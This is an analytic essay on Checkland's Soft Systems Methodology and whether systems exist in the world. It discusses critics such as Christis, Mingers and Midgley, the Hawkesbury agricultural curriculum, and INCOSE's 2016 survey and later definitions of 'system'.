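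Checkland and Poulter do not always keep to the undecidability argument either. They say that even rough use of SSM "will improve the quality of the thinking" of those who take part. This is a general causal claim, and they would need comparisons to support it. *Introduction to SSM 2023* describes the purpose of SSM as group learning, so researchers could begin by testing whether groups that use it learn more about their situation than groups that simply talk.

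For his own research, Checkland proposed a standard he called recoverability. Researchers state at the start which ideas they will use and what they will count as knowledge, so that an outsider can later follow how they reached their conclusions and dispute them. This is less strict than the repeatability required in physics, where a result from Berlin must also hold in Brisbane, because a human situation never recurs exactly. It is stricter than asking only for a plausible story, which he thought was too weak a standard because it would make social research hard to tell apart from writing novels.

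A study of Britain's National Health Service shows how this can work. Health authorities had begun to buy care from hospitals under contract, and a Lancaster team wanted to understand the new arrangement. The researchers first built a model of contracting from their own interests, without observing the health service. They used it to structure interviews with more than sixty people who worked there. Then they built a second model from the nouns and verbs those people had used. The difference between the two models was what the team had learned in this first phase. An outsider with the transcripts could pick out the words again and might find some the team had missed. But this would not show whether contracting improved patients' care, or whether different opening questions would have produced a different model.

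Most of the remaining evidence is testimony and case studies. *What is a Systems Approach?* suggests that the best point in SSM's favour may be that people have mostly considered it useful in practice. People who have spent weeks on a project have some reason to call it useful, but they also know things about their workplace that an outsider doesn't. Their reports are good evidence that SSM can help people talk about a difficult situation. They are weaker evidence that it helps more than a skilled chairperson would, and weaker still that the resulting changes do any good.

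Research on SSM in healthcare has settled little. Augustsson, Churruca and Braithwaite (2020), in *Change and improvement 50 years in the making*, reviewed its use there because, they said, nobody had sufficiently investigated the outcomes. *Improving the mental health care process in response to Covid-19 pandemic*, which applies SSM in the mental health division of a real prison, reports a search that found 69 relevant documents on SSM in healthcare, about 86 per cent of them case studies. These can show in detail how people used the method, but they seldom compare the results with those of a similar hospital or prison that didn't use it. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, reports some specialists' view that measuring the value of such methods in a unique situation is unlikely to be meaningful.

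Researchers can still measure the changes that people propose after using SSM. For *A mixed methods approach for the identification and assessment of workforce innovations*, a team spent 26 months talking to people involved in home healthcare in two London boroughs and watching how staff shared out visits. They used soft systems methods to describe the problems and find possible improvements, and separate mathematical models to estimate how much difference an improvement might make. Unlike the prison tables, the mathematical models have to represent the actual service, because an estimate of the hours a new rota would save is worthless if the model gets the nurses' visits wrong.

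## The learning cycle: is the inquiry itself a system in the world?

Checkland described SSM as a learning system. Each change that people agree on produces a new situation, and they can start inquiring again. *A bridge for two views* (Paucar-Caceres and Jerardino-Wiesenborn, 2020) calls this a never-ending learning cycle. It also says that SSM keeps the real world separate from the world of systems thinking so that its users will not see systems "out there". But the people who carry out an inquiry are in the real world themselves, walking around prisons, interviewing managers and arguing in front of flip charts. If their inquiry is a system, the real world seems to contain at least one system.

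### Three statements that cannot all be true

The puzzle comes from putting three statements together:

1. Nothing in the world is a system.
2. An inquiry that uses SSM is a system.
3. An inquiry that uses SSM takes place in the world.

Statement 3 is the hardest to give up. Discussions at the magazine company led it to set up a new unit, and only something that happens in the world can have that effect. Checkland also moved systemicity to the process of inquiry, and a process needs people and takes time. This counts against a defender who replies that SSM is a set of principles in a book and that principles have no location.

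Statement 2 has a weaker version, in which people only treat their inquiry as a system. "Learning system" is then one more model they can use to ask questions, such as whether anyone checks that the interviews are useful, or who would stop the study if it was going badly. These are good questions, but asking them starts a second inquiry, into the original one. If the word "system" applies to the inquiry and not to what people inquire into, it now applies to the second inquiry. Someone could inquire into that as well, and so on without end. The weaker version also gives the inquiry no special status, because an analyst can treat a prison as a system too.

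The remaining option is to exempt people's inquiry from statement 1, as the no-systems claim does. That exemption needs a reason, and the obvious reasons apply to other things as well. Like a school, an SSM study meets the Open University's definition of a system, because its interviews, models and discussions affect one another, together they do something, and somebody has identified them as a whole.

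A shared purpose does not reliably distinguish an inquiry from a factory, because the people in an inquiry may also want different things. In a study of a prison, the consultant may want a fee, the governor a report to show the ministry, and the teacher more classroom hours. A better reason to treat the inquiry differently is that the participants make it themselves. They can give it a step for checking progress and correcting mistakes, and they know it has that step because they put it there. But an engineer who designs the controls of a chemical plant can also know that the plant has such a step, for the same reason.

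### Hawkesbury's farming curriculum

Staff at Hawkesbury Agricultural College in Australia, which later became part of Western Sydney University, built a degree course around the idea that the inquiry is the system, though they did not start with that idea. In *Soft systems thinking, soft systems practice and the evolution of systemic development*, Bawden, Packham and Macadam (2025) recall that the college launched a radical new curriculum in 1981, before the staff knew Checkland's work. Students were to learn mainly from experience, and the academic content was agricultural systems, which the staff approached through hard systems thinking.

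The staff could not see how to fit their teaching method to the content. For example, a student might spend a week with a dairy farmer whose main worry was whether a daughter would take over the farm, then come back to a lecture on the farm as a system of soil, grass and cows, which would have had little to do with what the student had experienced.

Bawden and colleagues credit Checkland's shift of systemicity, and his picture of SSM as a learning system, with resolving this difficulty. If the students organise their own inquiry as a system, then learning from experience is already practice in systems thinking. The students can then ask about both the daughter's plans and the grass.

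Bawden (2005), in *Systemic development at Hawkesbury*, reports that students worked on real situations from the start of the course, often in groups, and that the staff deliberately chose situations that became messier over time. The staff had already redescribed the educational theorist David Kolb's cycle of learning from experience as a learning system. They later gave it three levels: learning about the matter in hand, learning about how one is learning, and learning about what counts as knowledge. On a farm with eroding soil, students might ask how to stop the erosion, then whether they should have interviewed anyone besides the owner, and then how far to trust the owner's memory of the hillside if it conflicts with a soil survey.

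Bawden calls a group like this a critical learning system. He defines it as a construct, in which people deliberately organise themselves as though they were a coherent whole, but he also writes of the groups' "own systemicity". This seems to move from the weak version of statement 2 to the strong one, but the move may be harmless here, because members who believe a description of their group can help to make it true. Students who think of themselves as a whole, for example, may start to check each other's notes and share out the interviews, and so actually work as one.

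The evidence that the shift helped is the testimony of three people who designed and led the programme, looking back over more than forty years. They are well placed to explain what helped the curriculum designers make progress, but they cannot show from their recollections that the graduates became better at helping farmers than graduates of an ordinary course. Bawden also admits that the principles behind this work have been very hard to put into practice in conventional agricultural colleges.

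### The farm's groundwater

Teachers can reorganise a curriculum by agreeing to, but farmers cannot reorganise a farm's ecology that way. Suppose a farmer clears deep-rooted trees to plant wheat, which has shallower roots. More rain gets past the roots, so the water table rises and brings up salt from deep in the soil. The salt kills some of the wheat, the thinner crop takes up less water, and the water table rises faster.

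If an extra 20 millimetres of rain reaches the groundwater each year, and water can fill a tenth of the soil's volume, the water table rises by 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200 millimetres a year. Starting ten metres down, it would come within two metres of the surface in forty years, even if the dying wheat did not speed up the rise.

All this would happen even if nobody ever studied the farm. Predicting it requires a model whose predicted water levels match measurements from a well, which is the kind of check Checkland described for a factory model. An SSM model of "a system to keep this family on the land" could help the family decide whether to replant the trees and who should pay for them, but it would not predict the salt.

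The Hawkesbury approach allowed both kinds of model. Bawden places the group of learners inside farming systems, food systems and rural systems, which have larger social and natural environments. He recommends hard methods for investigating changes to these "real world systems" and for limiting the harm those changes might do. His complaint about modern agriculture also depends on what happens outside people's inquiries. He argues that developers judged farming by production and productivity alone, while it was polluting land with pesticides, eroding soil and putting rural people out of work.

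Bawden therefore called the inquiry a system and still called the farm one. The shift solved a teaching problem and gave the staff no reason to stop thinking of the water, salt and wheat as a system. Someone who holds the no-systems claim could describe the farm without the word, but would have to include the loop that connects the water, salt and wheat, because a farmer who overlooks it will lose the crop.

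### Denying systems and declining to discuss them

Checkland may have denied that the world contains systems, or he may have suspended the question and built a method that works either way. Øgland and Kaasbøll (2026), in *Isomorphism in General System Theory*, leave both readings open. They write that thinkers like Checkland would say there are no real systems, then add that Checkland is "at least unwilling" to use the word for the reality of a situation. Armstrong, in *Elaborating a critical realist approach to soft systems methodology*, describes approaches like Checkland's as having "no presuppositions that the world is systemic". This is suspension, because someone can decline to assume that the world is systemic without assuming that it isn't.

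The suspension reading fits Checkland's words better. In a passage from their 1990 book, quoted by Probert (1994) in *The Epistemological Assumptions of the (Main) Soft System Methodology Advocates*, Checkland and J. Scholes object to people who say "education system" as if the arrangements for education "automatically meet the requirements of the notion 'system'". "Automatically" implies that some arrangements might meet the requirements. Checkland and Scholes say that such people confuse a possibly plausible description with the thing it describes, and they could not call the description possibly plausible if they thought it had to be false.

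Suspending judgement also removes the contradiction from the puzzle, because Checkland no longer asserts that nothing in the world is a system. He can say that people can organise an inquiry as a system and leave open whether anything else is one. This position gives him a reason to be careful with the word "system", and good reason to try several models in a prison, but it doesn't give him an objection to an engineer who has examined a chemical plant and concludes that it is a system.

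### Christis: does using a model contradict the theory?

Jac Christis, who wrote *Theory and practice of soft systems methodology*, suspects SSM of a performative contradiction. This means doing something that conflicts with what one is saying, like announcing out loud that one never speaks. The argument runs as follows:

1. According to SSM's theory, our concepts and models do not refer to things that exist independently of them.
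2. People who apply an SSM model to a situation do refer to such things.
3. So the practice of SSM contradicts its theory.

The second premise is sound. When an analyst uses the punishment model to ask how many people left prison late last year, the question is about prisoners and dates, which would have been the same if nobody had built the model.

The first premise is more doubtful. It fits a reading on which Checkland thinks people can speak only about their own ideas, but he took the existence of beech trees for granted. On the suspension reading, he can talk about prisoners, release dates and locked doors like anyone else, and only avoids saying that together they make up a system. Applying a model commits its user to the existence of the prisoners, but committing the user to the existence of systems takes a further step.

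A distinction that Christis draws from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, between language (how we speak) and discourse (what we say), can supply this step. People decide together what their words mean, but this does not determine which of their statements are true. A prison service can decide whether "late" means after noon or after midnight on the release date, but it then has to count the late releases to find out how many there were. Christis uses the distinction to avoid two mistakes. One is to think that things themselves fix the meanings of our words, and the other is to think that because we fix the meanings, we never speak about anything independent of us.

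The same distinction applies to the word "system". Checkland could reserve it for linked activities that somebody monitors and corrects. He would then have to look at a prison's release office to find out whether it qualifies. It might not, and he thought many so-called systems would not, but he could not know in advance that nothing does. The claim that there are no systems in the world is then either a sweeping statement of fact, which nobody has shown to be true, or a decision about how to use the word.

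Christis rejects the no-systems claim, one of the three claims from the opening section. He must also reject the device claim if it means that models refer to nothing. He can accept a milder version, because a model can refer to things without describing them correctly. For example, "Compare the penalty with the sentence" refers to something that a prison either does or doesn't do, and asking whether the prison does it is useful in both cases. Christis doesn't object to the boundary claim, since whether "the prison" includes the visitors' car park is a decision about how to speak.

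### Probert: where do our ideas come from?

Checkland and Scholes tell a story about the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The local people had never seen anyone ride a horse, so when they saw the riders dismount, they thought they were watching creatures that could divide in two. Checkland and Scholes think the story supports the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who they say held that ideas already in our minds structure what we see. They contrast him with the English philosopher John Locke, who they say saw the mind as a blank screen on which the world writes.

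Probert replies that this is not Kant's view. Kant asked what must be the case for anyone to experience an objective world, and did not believe that we have ideas before any experience. Probert finds the story closer to that of René Descartes, who thought that people are born with some ideas, build models of nature in their minds and need experiments to find out which are right. In other papers, from 1988 to 1992, Checkland wrote that all our ideas ultimately come from the world we perceive. That is Locke's view, and it conflicts with Descartes's belief that we are born with some ideas. Probert adds that Descartes and Locke were both writing about knowledge of nature, so starting from the individual observer does not set SSM apart from the natural sciences.

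Probert leaves open which of these philosophers was right, and does not reject any of the three claims about systems. The criticism still matters to them, because it weakens a tempting argument for the no-systems claim:

1. People know the world only through their own ideas.
2. "System" is one of those ideas.
3. So there are no systems in the world.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises, and the same reasoning would imply that there are no trees. Locke thought that our senses tell us that things exist outside us but do not reveal their underlying nature. Probert finds the same modified scepticism in Checkland, who in 1983 doubted that human perception and thought reveal "what reality is really like". That doubt is a reason to suspend judgement about whether reality contains systems, not to conclude that it contains none.

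Checkland's best reply to Probert is that SSM does not depend on any theory of where ideas come from. It requires only that people bring different ideas to the same situation, as a prison officer and a teacher do to a prison, whether they were born with those ideas or picked them up at work. The 1990 book already said that many, perhaps most, of our ideas come from experience. Checkland could drop the claim that some are inborn without changing the method.

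Probert also accuses SSM's advocates of assuming that experience can confirm or refute a single statement in isolation. The philosopher W. V. Quine held that we always test a statement together with a large set of background beliefs. If a flame test comes out the wrong colour, a chemist will wonder whether the sample was too small long before doubting the periodic table. Probert cites as evidence Checkland's support in 1981 for Karl Popper, who thought that scientists can often tell which of their hypotheses has failed.

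But Checkland's argument that SSM is undecidable aligns him with Quine, because it implies that an outsider can judge the user, methodology and situation only together. Probert makes a good case that Checkland's remarks about knowledge do not form one consistent theory, but a weaker case that they rest on this assumption.

### Mingers: systems that have effects

John Mingers wants to give systems thinking a different foundation. In *Systems Thinking, Critical Realism and Philosophy* (2014), he adopts critical realism, a philosophy associated mainly with Roy Bhaskar. Critical realists hold that the world exists independently of what anyone knows about it. They accept that our accounts of it are fallible and depend on our circumstances, but they think we can still judge some better than others.

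Mingers agrees with Checkland that people never have direct access to the world, free from perception and language, and that nobody can prove conclusively that a system exists. But to conclude from this that there are none would be what Bhaskar called the epistemic fallacy, which is to mistake a limit on what we can know for a limit on what there is. Mingers then offers an argument in favour of systems:

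1. If something has causal effects on the world, it exists, whether or not anyone can perceive it.
2. Some systems have causal effects.
3. So some systems exist.

One of his examples is the pilot light in a gas heater. A small flame heats a sensor, the warm sensor keeps a gas valve open, and the gas feeds the flame. The flame keeps itself going this way for months. If a draught blows it out, the sensor cools, the valve closes and somebody has to relight it. The flame, sensor and valve would not behave this way if they were disconnected from each other.

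A defender of the no-systems claim can reply, as with Ashby's pendulums, that "system" is only a name for how the parts are arranged. Mingers can answer that the arrangement determines whether a heater stays lit, and that a repairer has to discover the arrangement.

The second premise is less secure when nobody can observe the mechanism directly. Suppose an analyst attributes a prison's late releases to a hidden pattern of clerks copying each other's mistakes. Courts sending the papers late could cause the same delays, so the delays alone are not enough to establish which mechanism exists. Øgland and Kaasbøll note that critical realism remains controversial among systems thinkers. They prefer the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that scientific models should fit what people can observe, and that scientists need not claim truth about what nobody can observe.

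The choice of philosophy affects what an analyst does. Armstrong tried a critical realist version of SSM at a science association based mainly in Barcelona, with about 80 volunteers. Many volunteers left, and the association failed to meet some of its commitments. In ordinary SSM, an analyst would ask what these troubles mean to the people involved. A critical realist also asks what the world must be like for the troubles to occur, suggests mechanisms and tries to rule some out. Armstrong found that this made it easier to use existing research on how organisations manage performance. Checkland's version discourages bringing in such research. This is a single case, run by the researcher who was proposing the approach, so it is stronger evidence that the combination is workable than that it gives better results.

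Mingers thinks that observers draw at least some of the boundaries in the world. Someone looking at a central heating installation might be interested in what keeps the house at a steady temperature, in the flow of water through the pipes, or in the boiler and its gas supply, and would pick out a different system in each case. But the observer can choose wrongly. Someone who wants to explain the steady temperature but leaves out the thermostat can't explain why the boiler keeps switching off.

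Whether something is a boundary also depends on what might cross it. Skin is a boundary for light but not for X-rays, and a fence that keeps sheep in does not stop insects or the salty groundwater underneath. Living cells are a special case for Mingers, because a cell produces its own membrane and so separates itself from its surroundings whether or not anyone observes it.

Mingers rejects the no-systems claim outright. He accepts most of the boundary claim for things like central heating, but not for cells. He also denies that the device claim holds for all systems models, because he thinks ideas such as feedback explain what happens in the world and are "more than mere epistemological devices".

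Mingers could be fairer to Checkland. He warns that denying reality to systems concepts reduces them to an "essentially arbitrary language game". The prison models are not arbitrary, since each activity has to follow from a definition and we can answer the questions from the prison's records. Mingers also reports Checkland as holding that we cannot *assume* that systems exist in the external world, but soon afterwards treats this as *denying* that systems, and perhaps even objects, exist. The argument about the epistemic fallacy works against someone who denies that there are systems, but not against someone who has suspended the question.

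Critical realism also gives the simplest answer to the puzzle about inquiry. Mingers calls something a natural whole if its parts and the relations between them produce a property or behaviour that belongs only to the whole. A learning cycle could meet this test. If a group's interviews, models and discussions together led to a change that none of them would have produced separately, the inquiry was a system in the world. If the managers had already made up their minds and the workshops changed nothing, the inquiry was only described as a system. People can look for evidence of which happened, but finding out would be difficult, and Mingers warns that wholes are much harder to identify in social life than among physical things.

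### Midgley: starting from the boundary

Gerald Midgley, a systems researcher at the University of Hull, calls the argument over whether an external world exists a "rather futile debate". Midgley (2000), in *Systemic Intervention*, proposes a way around it. He objects to the split between subject and object, that is, between someone who knows and a thing that the person knows about. People who forget about the knower come to think that their own descriptions are perfectly objective. People who begin from the knower keep the same split and only change which side they favour. Midgley's alternative comes down to this:

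1. To describe a thing, someone has to draw a boundary around it.
2. To describe whoever knows about the thing, someone has to draw a boundary around them as well.
3. So a theory of knowledge should begin with the drawing of boundaries, and not with a ready-made knower or a ready-made thing.

In a study of a prison, the analyst has to decide whether prisoners' families are part of the situation. Somebody also has to decide who does the inquiring, which could be the analyst alone, the analyst and the governor, or a larger group that includes prisoners. These decisions affect each other, because a group that includes prisoners is much more likely to think families belong inside the boundary.

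In *Critical Systems Thinking, Systemic Intervention and Beyond*, Midgley and Rajagopalan describe Midgley's evaluation, with Claire Cohen, of a service in a northern English city. The service tried to move people with mental health problems out of police cells and prisons and into treatment. It did very well with people who had committed fairly minor offences and who responded to standard psychiatric drugs, but a substantial minority stayed in custody. An evaluator who drew the boundary around only the people the service suited would have reported a success. Midgley and Cohen used a list of twelve questions about who and what a plan takes into account. People can answer each question both for how things are and for how they ought to be, then discuss why their answers differ.

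Mingers admires this attention to boundaries but thinks that Midgley has not escaped the old debate. Midgley still needs a world to draw boundaries on and somebody able to draw them, and he says that every knower must include "sentient beings". Mingers also sees an endless regress. An analyst draws a boundary around the prison, a second person draws one around the analyst, and a third could draw one around the second. Mingers then asks whether all boundaries are only constructs of the observer. If they are, it is hard to see how Midgley can hope to change anything outside the observer's mind. If they are not, Midgley still has to explain how the boundaries people draw relate to the world.

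Midgley can answer much of this. He can accept that the world and the people in it exist without saying which boundaries the world contains. The regress ends in practice when nobody has a reason to question the next boundary, just as a court stops examining a witness's reliability when neither side disputes it. Midgley can also accept that the inquiry is a system in the same sense as anything else, because someone has drawn a boundary around it for a purpose, so unlike Checkland he doesn't need to treat it as a special case.

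The question of how boundaries relate to the world is harder for Midgley. A farmer and a neighbour could consult everyone affected, examine each other's assumptions and agree to treat their fence as the boundary for dealing with salt, and the groundwater would still pass under it. Midgley could say that hydrologists would draw the boundary elsewhere. But the reason to prefer theirs is that water levels in the wells on both sides rise together, which is a fact about the ground, not about who took part in the discussion.

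Midgley therefore accepts the boundary claim and extends it to the people doing the inquiring. He rejects the device claim only as a rule for every model, because he wants to keep what people have learned by treating models as descriptions and by treating them as tools. He takes no position on the no-systems claim, which belongs to the debate he is trying to avoid. Avoiding that debate works well enough for deciding whom to consult about the salt, but the farmer also needs to know where the water goes.

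## The INCOSE survey: do systems engineers think systems are real?

Checkland's distinction between hard and soft systems thinking includes the claim that systems engineers assume the world contains systems. This is a factual claim about what engineers think, so philosophers cannot settle it. Some evidence comes from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), a professional society. In 2016 its senior members began trying to agree on a definition of "system", and they ended up surveying one another.

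The fourth edition of INCOSE's handbook, current at the time, fits Checkland's description almost exactly. It defined a system as an integrated set of elements that "accomplish a defined objective". *Defining "System"* (Griego, 2017) reports that the handbook's editors added that the definitions "refer to systems in the real world", and that engineers must keep distinguishing those systems from representations of them. Checkland would have been right about systems engineers if they all believed what the handbook said.

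### An argument about nutcrackers

In May 2016 Dorothy McKinney, who chaired the INCOSE Fellows, asked a team led by Hillary Sillitto to write a definition of systems engineering that reflected the Fellows' consensus. About a hundred emails among the Fellows had already shown that they had no consensus, even about the word "system". INCOSE also had a practical reason to reconsider the word, because it wanted its members to work on natural resources, farming and ecosystems. The handbook's definition covered only things with a defined objective, so a river would not have counted as a system, even for engineers building a dam across it.

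The team collected about 100 definitions of "system" from the past 2,500 years, and its own members also disagreed about what counts as one. Griego records one member saying that every tool is a system. Another answered that a nutcracker cannot be one, because it does nothing until a person squeezes it, whereas a refrigerator regulates itself once it has power. Somebody then asked whether this meant that a cooling box full of ice is not a system. One member mentioned the systems engineer Derek Hitchins, who holds that even an aeroplane becomes a system only when the pilot steps in.

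Much of the disagreement in this exchange was about how to use the word "system", since everyone understood how a nutcracker works. The choice of word can still have consequences, because an engineer who thinks of the aeroplane without its pilot as a complete system may forget to ask what happens when the pilot misreads a dial.

The team suspected that the Fellows disagreed because they had different worldviews and had not stated them. To examine these worldviews, the team borrowed from the soft tradition. *Defining "System"* (Sillitto, Griego and colleagues, 2017) lists "Soft System Methods" as part of the team's approach.

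### Five questions, 59 people

The team sent a questionnaire to the Fellows in December 2016 and a slightly longer one to INCOSE's Systems Science Working Group the next month. The team asked both groups whether systems are real or mental, whether they can be natural as well as human-made, whether they exist only if an observer designates them, whether observers choose their boundaries, and which features are essential to a system. *What is a system?* (Sillitto 2018) gives the number of people who chose each answer.

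| Answer | Fellows (26) | Science group (33) | All (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems exist only in the real world | 1 | 5 | 6 (10%) |
| Systems are mental constructs | 4 | 6 | 10 (17%) |
| Systems can be either | 21 | 22 | 43 (73%) |
| Real-world systems can be natural or human-made | 25 | 32 | 57 (97%) |
| Systems exist only if a human observer designates them | 6 | 8 | 14 (24%) |
| Systems can exist without human observation or thought | 19 | 25 | 44 (75%) |
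| The boundary is always the observer's free choice | 5 | 4 | 9 (15%) |
| The observer may choose, but people can discover some boundaries by objective criteria | 20 | 24 | 44 (75%) |
| People can always discover the correct boundary | 1 | 5 | 6 (10%) |
| Emergent properties are essential | 22 | 27 | 49 (83%) |
| A defined purpose or goal is essential | 7 | 10 | 17 (29%) |

An emergent property here is one that the whole has but its parts, acting separately, do not. For example, a bicycle can carry a rider down the road, which none of its parts can do alone.

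*What do we mean by "system"?* (Sillitto, Dori and colleagues, 2018) gives the results in rounder numbers. Nearly 90 per cent of respondents considered emergent properties essential, and about 25 per cent considered a purpose essential. The paper classes about 20 per cent as constructivists, who think that systems are purely mental constructs, and about 80 per cent as moderate realists, who think that systems can exist both in the physical world and in the mind.

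The 20/80 split has no separate category for the six people who said that systems exist only in the real world, although the team gave them a worldview of their own. Counting them with the moderate realists makes the split 17 to 83, and leaving them out makes it 19 to 81, so either method could have produced the published figures. More accurately, 17 per cent were constructivists, 73 per cent were moderate realists and 10 per cent thought that systems are only physical.

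Published accounts also differ on how many people answered. Griego's summary gives 23 Fellows, but a later slide in the same talk gives 26, which matches Sillitto's table. The 23 was probably an earlier count. The 2018 slides give 60 responses, which is 26 plus 33, rounded up. The team's 2017 survey of about 200 people was a separate one, about what systems engineering is.

The constructivist share is therefore based on ten people. Even if the 59 had been a random sample of INCOSE's members, the true share could easily be anywhere from 10 to 28 per cent. The sample was not random. INCOSE's larger survey targeted the roughly 1,000 people who attend its two main meetings, and the Fellows and the science group are unusual even among those. People who join a group on systems science tend to have opinions about what a system is, whereas someone who designs train brakes may never have thought about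 it.

The two groups also answered slightly different questions. The Fellows could say that systems "are a mental construct", while the science group's version used the words "purely mental constructs". A Fellow who thought that describing a system always involves some mental construction might have agreed with the first wording but not the second.

Some respondents held a position that the 20/80 split doesn't show. Fourteen people said that systems exist only if a human observer designates them, but only ten said that systems are mental constructs. So at least four must believe that a system can be a real thing that becomes a system only when somebody picks it out. This is close to the Open University's definition, which also requires an interested observer.

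Of the 59 respondents, 53 said the observer has at least some freedom to choose a system's boundary. Most of those 53 also thought, much as Mingers does, that people can discover some boundaries by objective criteria. The popular answer combined two statements, so it does not show how often its supporters think people can do this. One might have been thinking only of living cells and another of nearly every machine. Sillitto suggests that some boundaries are harder to trace than others. All the parts of a bird move through the air together, so it is easy to draw a surface around them, but its blood vessels run through so much other tissue that a surface around them would be almost impossible to trace.

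### Seven worldviews

The team sorted the respondents into five groups by worldview. Three were the constructivists, the moderate realists and the strong realists, who think that systems are only physical. A few people were formal minimalists, who start from mathematics and call a real thing a system only if someone can model it as one. People in the fifth group use the word only for complex and living things, which keep themselves in balance and adapt when their surroundings change, so they would call a wolf pack a system but not a footbridge.

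Later correspondence added two more views. According to the first, nothing *is* a system, but people can describe anything as one. Griego had treated this as a kind of constructivism, and the two are close. According to the second, a system is a process. This view is appealing for something like a river, where the water is different every day but the flow continues. INCOSE's *Recommended Definitions of "System" and "Systems Engineering"* (2018) attributes it to Blockley.

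The seven worldviews address more than one question. Constructivists and the two kinds of realist disagree about where systems exist. People who reserve the word "system" for living and complex things are concerned with how much something must do to qualify, and Griego found this view uncorrelated with the first disagreement. Someone could think that systems exist in the physical world and still not consider a footbridge a system.

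The evidence for the five views is also uneven. According to the 2018 slides, they "popped out" of a cluster analysis, which groups people who gave similar answers. Griego's notes are more cautious, describing the formal minimalist view as hard to identify from the answers. The team knew about it mainly from emails, discussions and reading. Only one Fellow held the strong realist view.

Griego raises a difficulty for the constructivists. Most of them said that the parts of a system interact, but pieces of information cannot interact by themselves. For example, the thought of a pump does not push water through the thought of a pipe. A constructivist can reply that the model *represents* an interaction between a real pump and a real pipe. This is reasonable, but it concedes that the interaction happens outside the model, and a realist will then ask why the real pump and pipe should not count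 as the system.

Griego's slides link Checkland with the constructivists because in 1981 he called human activity systems intellectual constructs. But in his book that year he still counted some physical things as systems. His later position is just as hard to classify, because if he had suspended judgement about whether the world contains systems, none of the three answers to the first question would have suited him. The questionnaire had no option for suspending judgement, so it could not distinguish engineers who deny that there are systems in the world from engineers who see no need to decide.

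INCOSE's 2018 draft says nobody can prove which worldview is correct, because the worldviews are different ways of viewing the same world. The symposium slides go further and say no worldview is wrong. But systems cannot both exist only in the physical world and be purely mental constructs, so at least one of those two views is wrong unless their supporters mean different things by "system". Telling engineers to respect each other's worldviews may well have helped them work together, but it did not resolve the contradiction.

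### A definition that everyone could live with

Griego concluded in 2017 that there was "no possibility" of a single, agreed and useful definition of "system", and that INCOSE would not benefit from one. The team published one anyway, after considering more than 350 comments on a draft. *Systems Engineering and System Definitions* (Sillitto, Martin and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as parts arranged so that together they "exhibit behavior or meaning that the individual constituents do not".

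The definition covers physical systems, which consist of matter and energy and exhibit behaviour, and conceptual systems, which consist of information and exhibit meaning. A bicycle is physical, a novel is conceptual, and an airliner with its software and operating procedures combines the two. The general definition does not mention purpose. That appears in a separate definition of an engineered system, which people design or adapt "to achieve one or more intended purposes". A river can therefore now be a system without having an objective, though a dam still needs one because it is engineered.

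This is an accommodation in Checkland's sense, because without coming to share a worldview, the engineers found a sentence that most of them could use. INCOSE's public page *What is Systems Engineering?* now illustrates the definition with an orchestra and still divides systems into physical ones, conceptual ones and mixtures of the two.

In the 2019 definitions, the constructivists gave up more than the realists. Both constructivists and moderate realists accept that novels and equations are systems, but constructivists think that even an airliner is a system only in somebody's mind. The definitions count the airliner as a physical system. They require it to have effects that a sensor could detect in principle, even if nobody has detected them. The observer can therefore decide what to measure, but not whether the system exists.

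Sillitto and colleagues do include a paragraph on the constructivist perspective, in which systems "do not exist in the real world independently of the human mind" and the word "system" refers to a way of organising our thoughts. But the paragraph isn't consistently constructivist. It describes a system as something for an observer to recognise, and people normally recognise things that are already there. It also describes a system as a set of variables that are isolated enough to stay constant while people discuss them. An observer can choose the variables, as Ashby's experimenter did, but has to find out whether they are isolated enough.

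### Quayle's objection

At INCOSE's 2024 symposium in Dublin, Anthony Quayle, a retired engineer who had run a British defence company, criticised the 2019 definition in *System Revisited- Again* (Quayle, 2024). He complained that it leaves out emergence, wholeness, architecture and function, and called its division into physical and conceptual systems a "false binary distinction".

The complaint about emergence is weak. Sillitto and colleagues explain that behaviour or meaning that the parts lack is what people usually call emergence. They avoided the word because some engineers use it only for surprises. The word "binary" is also a little unfair, since they allow combinations and say that almost every engineered system is a combination.

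Quayle's complaint about the division itself is better. He points out that philosophers usually contrast concrete things with abstract ones, which is different from contrasting physical things with conceptual ones. He uses "concept" as the philosophy of mind does, to mean a basic unit of thought, so it is odd to call a whole novel or a tax code conceptual.

INCOSE's treatment of DNA shows a problem with the division. The 2018 draft defines a conceptual system as a product of thought but gives the genetic information in DNA as an example. In the 2019 version, a conceptual system has the meaning its creator or editor intended, and DNA can still store one. But unless somebody designed the DNA, its genetic information is not a product of thought and has no intended meaning.

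The trouble seems to come from asking at once whether a system consists of matter or information and whether it would still be a system if nobody had thought about it. An airliner is made of matter, but constructivists think it depends on a mind to be a system. The information in DNA is not a product of anyone's thought, but INCOSE puts it on the conceptual side. If the team had separated the questions, it could have classified the airliner without taking sides and the information in DNA without contradicting itself.

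Quayle's own scheme has a similar difficulty. He divides design into abstract, virtual and physical stages, and places software in the virtual stage because it does not exist physically but people make it appear to exist. But a program that controls a car's brakes exists as electrical states in a chip, and a fault in those states can stop the brakes from working. His distinction between a system's causal structure and its function is more persuasive. He says the parts and their relations cause the system's behaviour, while the designer determines what the behaviour is for. For example, an engineer can discover that a valve opens at a certain pressure, but somebody has to decide whether its purpose is to protect the boiler or to save fuel.

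He concludes that nobody can define "system" scientifically, because the idea is too far removed from any particular field. He suggests that INCOSE try defining particular kinds of engineered system instead. These narrower definitions would probably help engineers more than another general one, although he admits that they may not be scientific either.

### Which system the project is about

Working engineers can often avoid the general question, because a project needs only a system of interest. SEBoK's *System-of-Interest (glossary)* (2025) gives two definitions. In systems engineering, it is the system whose life cycle is under consideration, which is the wording of the 2015 edition of the international standard 15288. In systems science, it is the system of interest to an observer. Both definitions depend on somebody's attention, since a life cycle is under consideration only if someone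 considers it.

The current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), shows how the same thing can be the system of interest for one group and not for another. It defines an enabling system as one that supports the system of interest during its life cycle without necessarily contributing directly to its operation. A press that moulds brake pads is an enabling system for the engineers who design the brakes, but it is the system of interest for the company that builds the press, and the standard then applies to it in full.

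The standard also leaves some boundaries open. According to a note on operators, a person with the right knowledge, skills and procedures can count as an element of the system. According to another, whether someone operates *on* a system or is an operator *of* it depends on whether people put the operating instructions inside the boundary. For example, a badly worded pilot's checklist is a fault in the aircraft system if the airline treats the checklist as part of that system, but an outside influence that the aircraft must tolerate if the airline treats it as part of the environment.

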